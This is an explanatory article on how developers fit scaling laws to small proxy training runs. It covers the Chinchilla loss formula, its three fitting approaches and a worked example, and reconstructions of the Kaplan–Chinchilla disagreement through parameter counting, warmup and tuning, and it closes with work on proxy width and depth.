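# Using small-scale proxy experiments to fit scaling laws: model shape, tuning quality and checks on extrapolation

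## What a small-scale proxy experiment is and how a scaling law is fitted to it

A small-scale proxy experiment is a training run on a small, cheap model that a developer uses to learn about a much larger one. The small model is called a proxy model, and the training run for the large model is called the target run. Developers of large language models usually train a series of proxy models of different sizes, measure how well each predicts text, and fit a curve to the measurements. The formula for that curve is a scaling law. Developers extend the curve to the size of the target run to estimate how well the large model will predict text before paying to train it.

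Developers use small proxy experiments because they generally have enough compute for only one run at full size. They know how many chips they have and for how many weeks, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind study from which the usual formula comes, starts from this premise. Training runs have since grown. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications used to measure training compute. That is about 30 million times the 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPs needed to train a proxy with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 2 billion tokens of text (words or pieces of words). Trying five settings at full size would take five times the compute of a single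 run, and four of the models would be discarded. Researchers therefore extrapolate the settings from smaller runs, as *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, explains.

Proxies have three main uses. One is deciding how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and the amount of training text. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats this as the core of the subject. In the best-known case, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, none much above 16 billion parameters, and concluded that DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, was about four times too large for its compute budget. They then used the same amount of compute to train a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried.

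Developers also use proxies to choose between methods, such as two architectures, two optimizers or two ways of filtering the training data. *Predictable Scaling* (Zhong, 2026) describes the practice for recommendation models, where one full-scale test of a candidate change takes thousands of GPU-hours. Scaled-down versions ranked the changes correctly with 79–88% less compute. The proxies therefore still used 12–21% of the full-scale compute, a far shorter extrapolation than language-model developers usually have to make.

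The remaining use is forecasting how good the target run will be. In 2024, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* reported an accurate prediction for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, using experiments that together took 300 times less compute. Such a forecast helps a developer decide whether a run is worth its price, and engineers can compare the run against it while training is under way.

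### Loss, size, data and compute

Model quality here is nearly always measured by loss. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69; if it was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Scaling laws use the average loss over a large body of text, and lower is better. Some developers quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the average loss and carries the same information. A perplexity of 8 is what a model would get if it always split its probability evenly among eight tokens, one of them correct.

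The text should be held out, meaning that the model did not train on it, and it has to be the same for every model in the comparison, because some kinds of text are much easier to predict than others. Chinchilla, for example, needed 0.34 bits per byte on GitHub code, 0.68 on a collection of books and 1.11 on generated mathematics problems. When OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models in November 2026, it therefore measured them all on one fixed dataset from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

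Loss here means the loss from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that later turns the model into an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls it an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, goes further and argues that most other techniques only make use of what pretraining produces.

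Three quantities describe the scale of a run. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute in FLOPs. They are tied together by a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 comes from counting operations per token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which is 4. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the rule with a full count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. The rule is less accurate for models that read very long inputs, because part of the work per token grows with input length.

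Models with the same N can have different shapes. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token between layers. The parameter count rises in proportion to the depth and to the square of the width. Gopher and Chinchilla both have 80 layers, but Gopher is 16,384 wide and Chinchilla is 8,192 wide, so Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters. Proxies are both shallower and narrower. In the same study, the 73-million-parameter model had 10 layers and a width of 640, and the 6.8-billion-parameter model had 40 layers and a width of 3,584.

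Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose before training starts. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size is the number of tokens used for each update. Developers also choose a schedule for lowering the learning rate during the run, called learning-rate decay. Hoffmann and colleagues lowered theirs tenfold by the end of each run. Good values vary with model size. The smallest proxies in their study had a peak learning rate of 2 × 10^-4, compared with 1 × 10^-4 for Chinchilla and 4 × 10^-5 for Gopher.

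### The loss formula and the best split of compute

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed, and that most later work uses or modifies, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training. The proxy experiments are used to estimate the constants E, A, B, α and β. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict the next word of a novel with certainty. A/N^α is the additional loss from having only N parameters, because even a perfectly trained model of that size falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the additional loss from training on only D tokens.

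Both penalties are power laws, so multiplying N by ten always divides the model-size penalty by the same factor, whether N started at a million or a billion. Each penalty is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, but the loss itself flattens out as it approaches E. Fitting a straight line to the raw losses on these axes therefore assumes that E is zero.

Some theory supports this shape, but it does not determine the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to mathematical results that suggested exponents of about one half, but their data gave 0.34 and 0.28. The constants also vary between model families. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) defines a family as a set of models that share an architecture and training data and differ only in N and D. It estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published models and often found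 dramatic differences between families in all five constants, so a scaling law holds, at best, for one family.

The best split of a compute budget follows from the formula with a little calculus. Fix C. Choosing N then also settles D, because D = C/(6N), and the loss becomes a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and swells the third, since a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The minimum lies where the derivative is zero. Multiplying that condition by N and putting D back in gives

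αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by just as much as one per cent more tokens. Substituting for D once more and solving for N gives

N_opt = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

So the compute-optimal model size is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). The data exponent β is in the numerator because, when β is large, extra text reduces the data penalty quickly, so a modest amount of text is enough and the remaining compute is better used on more parameters. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and parameters and tokens should grow in proportion. The irreducible loss E does not appear in the rule, so a study can get E wrong and still divide its compute well, though its forecast of the final loss will be less accurate.

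Equal growth is the source of the well-known rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio at which DeepMind trained Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model will often train a smaller one on far more text, because the smaller model is cheaper to run. According to Czech and colleagues, developers typically overtrain small and medium production models in this way, but still often train their largest ones close to the compute-optimal split.

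### Three ways to fit the curve

Hoffmann and colleagues got from their training runs to a scaling rule by three routes, and the numbers they gave them have stuck.

Approach 1 in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" uses the lower envelope of the training curves, which is the lowest loss that any run reached at each amount of compute. The experiment covered models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, with each size trained four times using learning-rate schedules whose lengths spanned a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 compute values, the method takes the run with the lowest loss and records its model size. A power law fitted to those sizes gave N_opt proportional to C^0.50, where N_opt is the optimal model size and C is compute.

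Approach 2 trains a range of model sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, with the number of training tokens set so that every run at a given budget uses the same compute. The losses at each budget form a U-shaped IsoFLOP curve, with models that are too small on one side and models trained on too little text on the other. A parabola fitted to loss against the logarithm of model size estimates the model size with the lowest loss at that budget. A straight line fitted to these nine sizes against compute, on logarithmic axes, gives the exponent for how optimal model size grows with compute, here 0.49. The method is simple, and Czech and colleagues list DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users.

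Approach 3 fits the formula to all the final losses in the dataset at once, searching for the values of E, A, B, α and β that bring it as close to them as possible. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the losses and used an error measure, the Huber loss, that limits the influence of outlying runs. They started the search from a grid of values to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution. The fit gave an exponent of 0.46.

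Approaches 1 and 2 suit a developer who wants to find the best ratio of parameters to tokens, but forecasting the loss requires a further fit. Approach 3 predicts the loss for any combination of N and D, including those used in the overtrained models that companies release, which is why Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* page rates it the most widely applicable. None of the three describes what happens in the middle of a run. *Universal scaling law* (2026) attempts to extend the formula to the whole course of training.

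The three exponents are close to one another, and all of them contradict an earlier OpenAI estimate of 0.73. Over a long extrapolation, though, their predictions diverge. For a 67-billion-parameter model, Approach 1 called for 1.5 trillion tokens and Approach 3 for 4.1 trillion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced Approach 3's outlying exponent to a search that had stopped too early. Their fit to 240 of the original data points gave 0.51.

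### A worked example

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed in 2022 were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They describe one company's models and data from that time, so the figures here are historical and only illustrate the arithmetic. Take a proxy and a target with the same 20 tokens per parameter:

| | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 100 million | 10 billion |
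| Tokens, D | 2 billion | 200 billion |
| Compute, 6ND | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Model-size penalty, A/N^α | 0.774 | 0.162 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 1.021 | 0.281 |
| Predicted loss | 3.49 | 2.13 |

The target has 100 times the parameters and 100 times the tokens, so it uses 10,000 times the compute. The predicted loss falls from 3.49 to 2.13, which corresponds to a drop in perplexity from about 33 to about 8. Returns diminish steeply. With these constants, halving the model-size penalty takes nearly 8 times the parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about 12 times the tokens.

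The printed constants fit the original data poorly, partly because of rounding. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. It gives a loss of 3.44 for the proxy and the same 2.13 for the target. However, the target is 0.44 above the irreducible loss with the 2022 constants and only 0.31 above it with the refit, a difference that would matter to a developer deciding whether to scale up again.

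The two fits also disagree about how to split compute between parameters and tokens. For the target's budget, the refit puts the optimum almost exactly at 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. The 2022 constants favour about 5.6 billion parameters and 357 billion tokens, or 64 tokens per parameter. Yet by those same constants, switching from the first allocation to the second would lower the loss by only 0.007. Because the loss is very flat near its minimum, a moderate error in model size does little harm, but the minimum is hard to locate from noisy runs.

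### What the fit takes for granted

The formula has no term for the learning rate, the batch size or the shape of the model. The fit attributes each proxy's loss to its N parameters and D tokens, so if a proxy did worse than it could have, the extra loss changes the fitted constants. Li and colleagues note that the losses of the individual runs used in a fit depend heavily on hyperparameters, and that the best hyperparameters change with scale.

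A mismatched learning-rate schedule can raise the loss even when N and D stay the same. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the final loss was noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run, which left the learning rate too high at the end. For the same reason, the loss measured early in a long run is higher than the final loss of a run planned to stop at that point.

An error that is the same in every proxy run does limited harm. If each proxy's loss is 0.05 higher than it could have been, the fit raises E by 0.05 and leaves the other constants unchanged. The recommended split therefore stays the same, and the forecast is correct for a target run whose loss is also 0.05 too high.

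Tuning errors distort a forecast more when they differ between proxies. A second proxy in the example could have 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, for which the 2022 constants predict a loss of 2.58. If a badly chosen learning rate leaves its loss at 2.63 while the 100-million-parameter proxy is perfectly tuned, a power law fitted through the two points with E fixed at 1.69 forecasts a loss of 2.18 for the 10-billion-parameter target. Well-tuned proxies would have given 2.13. That difference is about the same as the effect of halving the training compute, and the fit shows no sign of the error because the two points lie exactly on the curve. If the small proxy had been the badly tuned one, the curve would have been too steep and the forecast too optimistic. Every use of a scaling law therefore assumes that each proxy reached the lowest loss possible at its size, or at least that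 all the proxies were equally far from it.

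## Why the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws disagreed

OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to estimate that the compute-optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5. Later work traced most of the disagreement to choices that distorted the results of the smallest models, making this the best-documented case of decisions in small experiments changing a recommendation for large models.

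With 1,000 times the compute, the Kaplan rule calls for about 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as many tokens, while the Chinchilla rule calls for about 32 times as many of each. Developers built very large models while the Kaplan rule was the standard guidance. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter, and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG was trained on only about half a token per parameter.

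Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two rules at 10^21 FLOPs, where the Kaplan rule gives an optimal model size of 4.68 billion parameters and their own gives 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower final loss. The predicted optimal sizes differ by a factor of 1.6 at that budget and by a factor of about seven at Gopher's budget, which is nearly 600 times larger.

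The exponent of 0.73 was already a corrected figure. Kaplan and colleagues used a batch of 2^19 tokens, about 524,000, for most of their runs, and their raw results gave an exponent of 0.88. They recognized that this batch was inefficient for small models, because larger batches bring diminishing returns above a critical size, which is smaller when the loss is high. They therefore estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a very small batch. By their formula, a run that reached a loss of 6 would have needed about a fourteenth of the compute it used, and a run that reached a loss of 3 would have needed about two thirds. The correction reduced the compute estimates for small models by a much larger factor than those for large models, which lowered the exponent to 0.73.

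Hoffmann and colleagues attributed most of the remaining gap to learning-rate decay. The OpenAI team had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all its models and had taken losses from partway through, which made short training look worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of theirs had more than 500 million. The training text seemed to matter less, since they got exponents of 0.50 on C4, a web dataset, and 0.53 on GitHub code.

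They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the raw data from 2020 are not public, so outsiders could not settle the question by reanalysing the original runs, and someone had to repeat the experiment.

### Closing the gap one step at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, investigated the disagreement with over 900 training runs. They used 16 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and twelve compute budgets between 1.25 × 10^16 and 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs. They estimated the exponent from IsoFLOP curves, much as in Approach 2 of the Chinchilla study. They first copied the OpenAI study's batch size, learning-rate schedule and method of counting parameters, then corrected one thing at a time. They repeated the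 experiments on RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2, the latter being closer to the text that OpenAI used.

| Set-up | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Range of optimal tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb | Growth in optimal size for 1,000 times the compute, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the Kaplan set-up | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 | 320 times |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 | 131 times |
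| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 | 64 times |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 | 52 times |
| Batch size, learning rate and β2 tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 | 31 times |

The first correction concerns the last layer, or head, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of both N and C. The head turns the final list of numbers for a token into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, so its parameter count is the width times the vocabulary size, here 50,432. The parameter counts of the other layers grow with the square of the width, so the head makes up most of a narrow model but a much smaller share of a wide one. It held 93.5% of the parameters in the smallest model, which had 3 layers and a width of 96, and 8.4% in the largest, which had 30 layers and a width of 1,504.

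For the smallest model, this omission divides both the parameter count and the compute by about 16. If optimal size grows with the square root of compute, dividing the compute by 16 should divide the optimal size by only 4, so the smallest model's point lands about four times too low on the graph. The largest model's point hardly moves, so a line through the two is too steep.

Warmup is the period at the start of a run in which the learning rate climbs to its peak. The OpenAI team used 3,000 warmup updates for every model, or 1.57 billion tokens at their batch size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model needs only about 100 million tokens, so its whole run would fall within the first fifteenth of the warmup, when the learning rate is close to zero. A 901-million-parameter model needs about 18 billion tokens and spends less than a tenth of them on warmup. Small models did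 better if they trained long enough to get past the warmup. At low budgets the method therefore favoured runs with too many tokens and too few parameters, which again made the line too steep.

Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters. They checked this rule on a 108-million-parameter model trained on about 2.1 billion tokens. Its loss was 3.532 with the new warmup and 3.586 with a warmup 16 times longer, which is close to the length OpenAI had used.

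Learning-rate decay affected the exponent much less. The original schedule lasted 131 billion tokens, but no budget in the new experiment required more than 10 billion, so the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5% at the points used in the fit. Porian and colleagues gave each run its own schedule, which doubled the compute needed for the experiment, and the exponent moved only from 0.602 to 0.571. Decay did lower the losses substantially, but presumably by similar amounts for the different model sizes at each budget, which would leave the best size nearly unchanged.

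The last correction was to tune the optimizer separately for each model size. With a batch of 524,000 tokens, a 5-million-parameter model gets through its 100 million tokens in about 200 updates, which is probably too few. Smaller batches allow more updates but give noisier gradients, which the optimizer uses to adjust each parameter. The learning rate and β2 then need retuning. β2 controls how long the size of past gradients affects new updates.

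Porian and colleagues tested 642 combinations of settings on six models with up to 221 million parameters, then fitted rules for the best batch size and learning rate at each model size. For the smallest model, the rules cut the batch to about 41,000 tokens and raised the learning rate from 0.003 to 0.013. For the 220-million-parameter model, they left the batch unchanged and raised the learning rate only to 0.0038. With a constant learning rate, the exponent relating optimal model size to compute was 0.497, so the Chinchilla result does not depend on learning-rate decay. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, the fit gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

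The original errors did not show up in the quality of the fit. On RefinedWeb the uncorrected points lay on a straight line with an R² of 0.999, and the 95% confidence interval for the exponent ran from 0.82 to 0.85, far above 0.5. Such an interval accounts for noise in the runs but not for a bias they all share. The curve of lowest loss against compute did not reveal the errors either, because it was nearly the same for the first and last set-ups. Poor training had raised the losses of the small models, but leaving the head out of the compute count had lowered their apparent compute by enough to hide this. The range of recommended token ratios was a better sign of a problem, since it ran from 1,536 tokens per parameter down to 8 within one set of proxies.

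Two limitations of the experiments make the exponent of 0.497 less certain. The largest compute budget was less than a hundredth of the largest that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their IsoFLOP curves. The tuning runs all used 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the exponent towards the Chinchilla value. But Porian and colleagues estimated that ideal tuning at every ratio of tokens to parameters would have moved the exponent by less than 0.032, and away from the Kaplan value.

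### How uncounted embeddings bend the curve

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a simpler explanation at about the same time, mostly with algebra. They attributed much of the gap to leaving out embedding parameters in a study of small models. The embedding is the table that gives each vocabulary entry its list of numbers at the input. It is the same size as the head, and many models use one matrix for both, so the two explanations largely concern the same omission. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out because models of different depths then fell on a single curve.

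If a developer keeps the ratio of width to depth fixed, width grows with the cube root of the non-embedding parameter count N, and so does the embedding. The total is then

N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

Pearce and Song fitted ω to the models in the Chinchilla study and got about 47,500. By this formula, embeddings make up 83% of the parameters in a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters. Their share falls to half at about 10 million, 5% at 1 billion and 0.2% at 100 billion. The smallest OpenAI model had 768 non-embedding parameters, so the OpenAI study covered nearly all of this decline.

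Putting the formula into the Chinchilla loss law gives

L = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + B(6N/C)^β

where C is now compute without embeddings. The best N for a given C no longer follows a power law. On logarithmic axes the relationship is a curve, and its slope depends on where one measures it. With the constants from the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla data, the slope is 0.76 for extremely small models and rises to nearly 1 at around 2 million non-embedding parameters. It then falls towards 0.51 for large ones. A straight line fitted to the lower part of this curve has a slope well above one half, even if the true exponent is 0.51 throughout.

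To see what the OpenAI team would have found, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla law for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion. A power law fitted to these curves had an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. Pearce and Song then trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

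These small runs also contradict the explanation based on decay. With all parameters counted, the exponent was 0.46 when each model had a single run with its own decay schedule, and 0.49 with six runs of different lengths per model. Moving towards the Chinchilla procedure therefore raised the exponent slightly. Using one learning rate for all five models had a larger effect and gave an exponent of 0.58.

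Much the same analysis explains a second disagreement, about how fast the loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law with no irreducible loss and got an exponent of 0.057. The Chinchilla data give 0.155 to 0.178 for the part of the loss above the irreducible loss E. When Pearce and Song fitted the Kaplan formula to their artificial curves, they got 0.066 to 0.069. They recommend that researchers count all parameters and include an irreducible loss in the formula.

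### Which counting errors matter

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the parameter counts of 50 models in the Chinchilla study from the widths and depths that Hoffmann and colleagues had printed. The standard formula gave a different count from the printed one for every model, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. A formula with a larger term for attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another, matched the printed count for 44 of the 50.

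The discrepancy had little effect on the result. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the scaling law with each set of counts, and the best ratio stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter. For every tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell by about 1.2 with the printed counts and about 0.6 with the standard formula, although the uncertainty is too large to conclude much from the difference.

They then deliberately distorted the counts to see which errors would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same number mostly changes the constant A. The recommended ratio rises or falls, but it is still the same at every budget. Random errors in individual counts mainly widen the confidence intervals, although very large ones also raise the ratio.

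Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters distorts the fit more, because it changes a small model's count by a much larger percentage than a large one's. Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters, when the smallest model had 42 million. The fitted α ranged from 0.20 after the largest subtraction to 0.48 after the largest addition. With β near 0.37, optimal model size would grow as C^0.65 in the first case and C^0.43 in the second. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly this type of error, and it moves the exponent toward Kaplan's. Errors that grow or shrink steadily with model size also make the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters change with compute.

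Moderate errors in counting parameters change the Chinchilla rule little, partly because embeddings were a small share of the parameters in most of the models used to fit it. These experiments tested only errors in the parameter count, N. They don't show how much the rule would change if the proxies were badly tuned, which makes the loss wrong even when N is right.

### How much was counting and how much was training

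The miscount is the largest single cause in both reconstructions, but they differ widely on how much the other causes contribute. Pearce and Song regard the other differences as minor. In Porian and colleagues' RefinedWeb experiments, counting the head contributed 0.13 of the total change of 0.34. Shortening the warmup contributed 0.10, and so did tuning the optimizer, if the experiment with decay is left out.

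Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues partly because they tried to explain different numbers. Pearce and Song started from the published 0.73, and Porian and colleagues from the raw 0.88. When Porian and colleagues put the miscount and the long warmup back into their tuned set-up, they got 0.717. OpenAI's correction for batch size had evidently had much the same effect as tuning, so the published figure is probably due mostly to the miscount and the warmup, and little to poor tuning of the optimizer.

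It is harder to determine how much of the disagreement came from the miscount and how much from the warmup. Pearce and Song get an exponent of 0.74 or more from the miscount alone, which would leave nothing to attribute to the warmup. But their training runs used about a thousandth of the compute in the larger study, and their algebra implies that the effect of the miscount depends on which model sizes enter the fit. Porian and colleagues measured the effect of the count while the warmup was still too long. Making the corrections in a different order might have given each cause a different share, so there may be no single correct percentage.

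Newer results disagree about how much of the discrepancy comes from the way parameters are counted. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports three exponents from the same runs: 0.75 excluding embeddings and the head, 0.62 counting the parameters used in matrix multiplications, and 0.56 counting all parameters. All three fits were equally good. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) obtained 0.742 without embeddings for two-layer transformers, and also attributes a major part of the discrepancy to the parameter count. By contrast, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that the choice of count made little difference compared with tuning and learning-rate decay.

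All of these errors shrink as models grow, because the head becomes a negligible share of the total, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the optimizer settings. They remain a problem for anyone who fits a scaling law to small proxies. A developer can test for the miscount by refitting existing runs with a different definition of N. If the exponent shifts a lot, the smallest models are distorting the fit. Testing the warmup and the batch size requires new training runs.

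## Choosing the width and depth of the proxy models

A developer who has decided how many parameters a proxy should have must still choose its shape, because many combinations of width and depth give the same count. Without its embeddings, a standard transformer has roughly

N ≈ 12 × depth × width²

parameters. In each layer, attention contributes about 4 × width² of them. The feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, contributes about 8 × width². The formula gives similar counts for three very different models from Gemstones, a public set of models that researchers built to study shape:

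| Width × depth | Aspect ratio (width ÷ depth) | 12 × depth × width² | Full count, with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1280 × 36 | 36 | 708 million | 1.01 billion |
| 1792 × 18 | 100 | 694 million | 1.05 billion |
| 2560 × 8 | 320 | 629 million | 1.04 billion |

The full counts are higher mainly because these models have three matrices in each feed-forward network instead of the usual two, and because the counts include embeddings. Embeddings make up 13% of the parameters in the narrowest model and 25% in the widest, so a developer who leaves them out undercounts some shapes more than others.

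### How a drifting shape distorts the fit

Developers usually increase width and depth together as they build larger proxies, but seldom in proportion. In the Chinchilla study, the ratio of width to depth was 64 for the 73-million-parameter model and 90 for the 6.8-billion-parameter one. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found that depth in this family of models grows roughly as width to the power 0.67, so the number of layers rises by only about 60% when the width doubles.

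The usual loss formula has no term for shape, so a poorly shaped proxy distorts the fit in the same way as a badly tuned one. Consider a case where a 100-million-parameter proxy is well shaped but the shape of a 1-billion-parameter proxy raises its loss by 1%. With the 2022 Chinchilla constants, the forecast loss for a 10-billion-parameter target would rise from 2.13 to 2.16, and the developer would underestimate how much scale helps.

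Drift in aspect ratio is a problem only if the target model departs from the trend, for instance because engineers choose its depth to suit their hardware. If the target continues the trend, the fitted curve describes the models that the developer will build. A developer can check for a departure by plotting aspect ratio against N for all the proxies and the target, and plotting the errors of the fit against aspect ratio.

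### Early evidence that shape matters little

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of nearly equal size and varied one feature of their shape at a time. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 (an aspect ratio of 715) came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 (an aspect ratio of 33). Only models with fewer than two layers or extremely deep and narrow ones departed much from the trend of loss against model size. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that loss depends strongly on scale and very weakly on shape.

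Under the team's own scaling law, loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so improving loss by only 3% takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. A developer comparing two architectures could easily mistake a 3% gap in loss for a real advantage.

Other researchers found limits to this result. As McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Gemstones*, Levine and colleagues found in 2020 that the best depth for large models grows only with the logarithm of their width, so large models should be relatively wide. In 2022, Tay and colleagues found that shape had little effect on perplexity after pretraining but a strong effect on performance after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Two proxies with the same pretraining loss may therefore perform differently after fine-tuning.

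Many developers settled on an aspect ratio of about 100 and kept it as their models grew. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, point out that existing theory cannot show that a fixed ratio is compute-optimal. The practice is based on experiments, most of which covered a narrow range of shapes.

### The Gemstones experiments

McLeish and colleagues trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, using 11 widths from 256 to 3,072 and 18 depths from 3 to 80. They grouped the models by size and trained up to five shapes in each of the smaller groups. In each of the larger groups, they trained one model with a conventional aspect ratio, one wide model and one deep model. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens of Dolma, a public text collection, in batches of about 4 million tokens. They kept the learning rate constant after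 a short warmup, so every checkpoint could serve as a data point. They saved a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens and released over 4,000.

They added two sets of runs. In one, they repeated the first 100 billion tokens of training with half the learning rate. In the other, they took the checkpoints at every 10 billion tokens up to 100 billion and trained each on 10% more tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero, a step called cooldown.

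The team also had to replace the rule C ≈ 6ND, because it miscounts compute for unusual shapes. Looking up input embeddings takes almost no compute, so the rule overstates the compute of wide, shallow models, in which embeddings are a large share of N. The rule also omits the compute that attention uses to relate tokens to one another, which is proportionally greatest in narrow models.

### Fitting a curve to models of many shapes

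Approach 1 of the Chinchilla study, which keeps the best run in each of many narrow bins of compute, works poorly on such a collection. If the models differ only in size and the sizes are close together, every model is the best choice at some budget. If shape varies as well, some models are never the best choice, and there are wide gaps between the budgets at which the other models are best. Within a gap, the best available run may still be a poor choice for its budget.

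McLeish and colleagues therefore fitted a lower convex hull to the checkpoints, plotted by compute and loss. The hull follows the path of a string pulled tight against the underside of the points. At compute x, it gives the lowest loss that any weighted average of the measured points can give at x. Only a few checkpoints lie on the hull, and the method discards the rest.

For example, three runs might use 1, 2 and 3 units of compute and reach losses of 3.00, 2.92 and 2.70. A straight line from the first run to the third passes through a loss of 2.85 at 2 units. The middle run lies above the line, so the method drops it, even if it was the best run in its bin. The researchers then fit a power law to the model sizes at the remaining points.

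Because so few points remain, the result depends on which checkpoints are available. Sampling the runs every 10 billion tokens instead of every 2 billion noticeably changed the Approach 1 law but made little difference to Approach 3, which uses all the data.

### What moved the exponent

The team estimated how optimal model size grows with compute from several subsets of the data:

| Runs in the fit | Approach 1 | Approach 3 | Approach 1, no embeddings | Approach 3, no embeddings |
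|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, up to 350 billion | 0.458 | 0.697 | 0.569 | 0.714 |
| First 100 billion tokens only | 0.499 | 0.699 | 0.627 | 0.703 |
| Above 120 billion tokens only | 0.799 | 0.752 | 0.967 | 0.735 |
| Halved learning rate, up to 100 billion | 0.513 | 0.674 | 0.622 | 0.693 |
| After cooldown, 11 to 110 billion | 0.597 | 0.699 | 0.724 | 0.710 |

With embeddings counted, the Approach 1 exponents span 0.34 and the Approach 3 exponents only 0.08. Approach 3 is therefore steadier, but it may not be more accurate. On the full data, the two methods' exponents differ by 0.24, so using 1,000 times the compute would mean a model 24 times larger under Approach 1 and 123 times larger under Approach 3.

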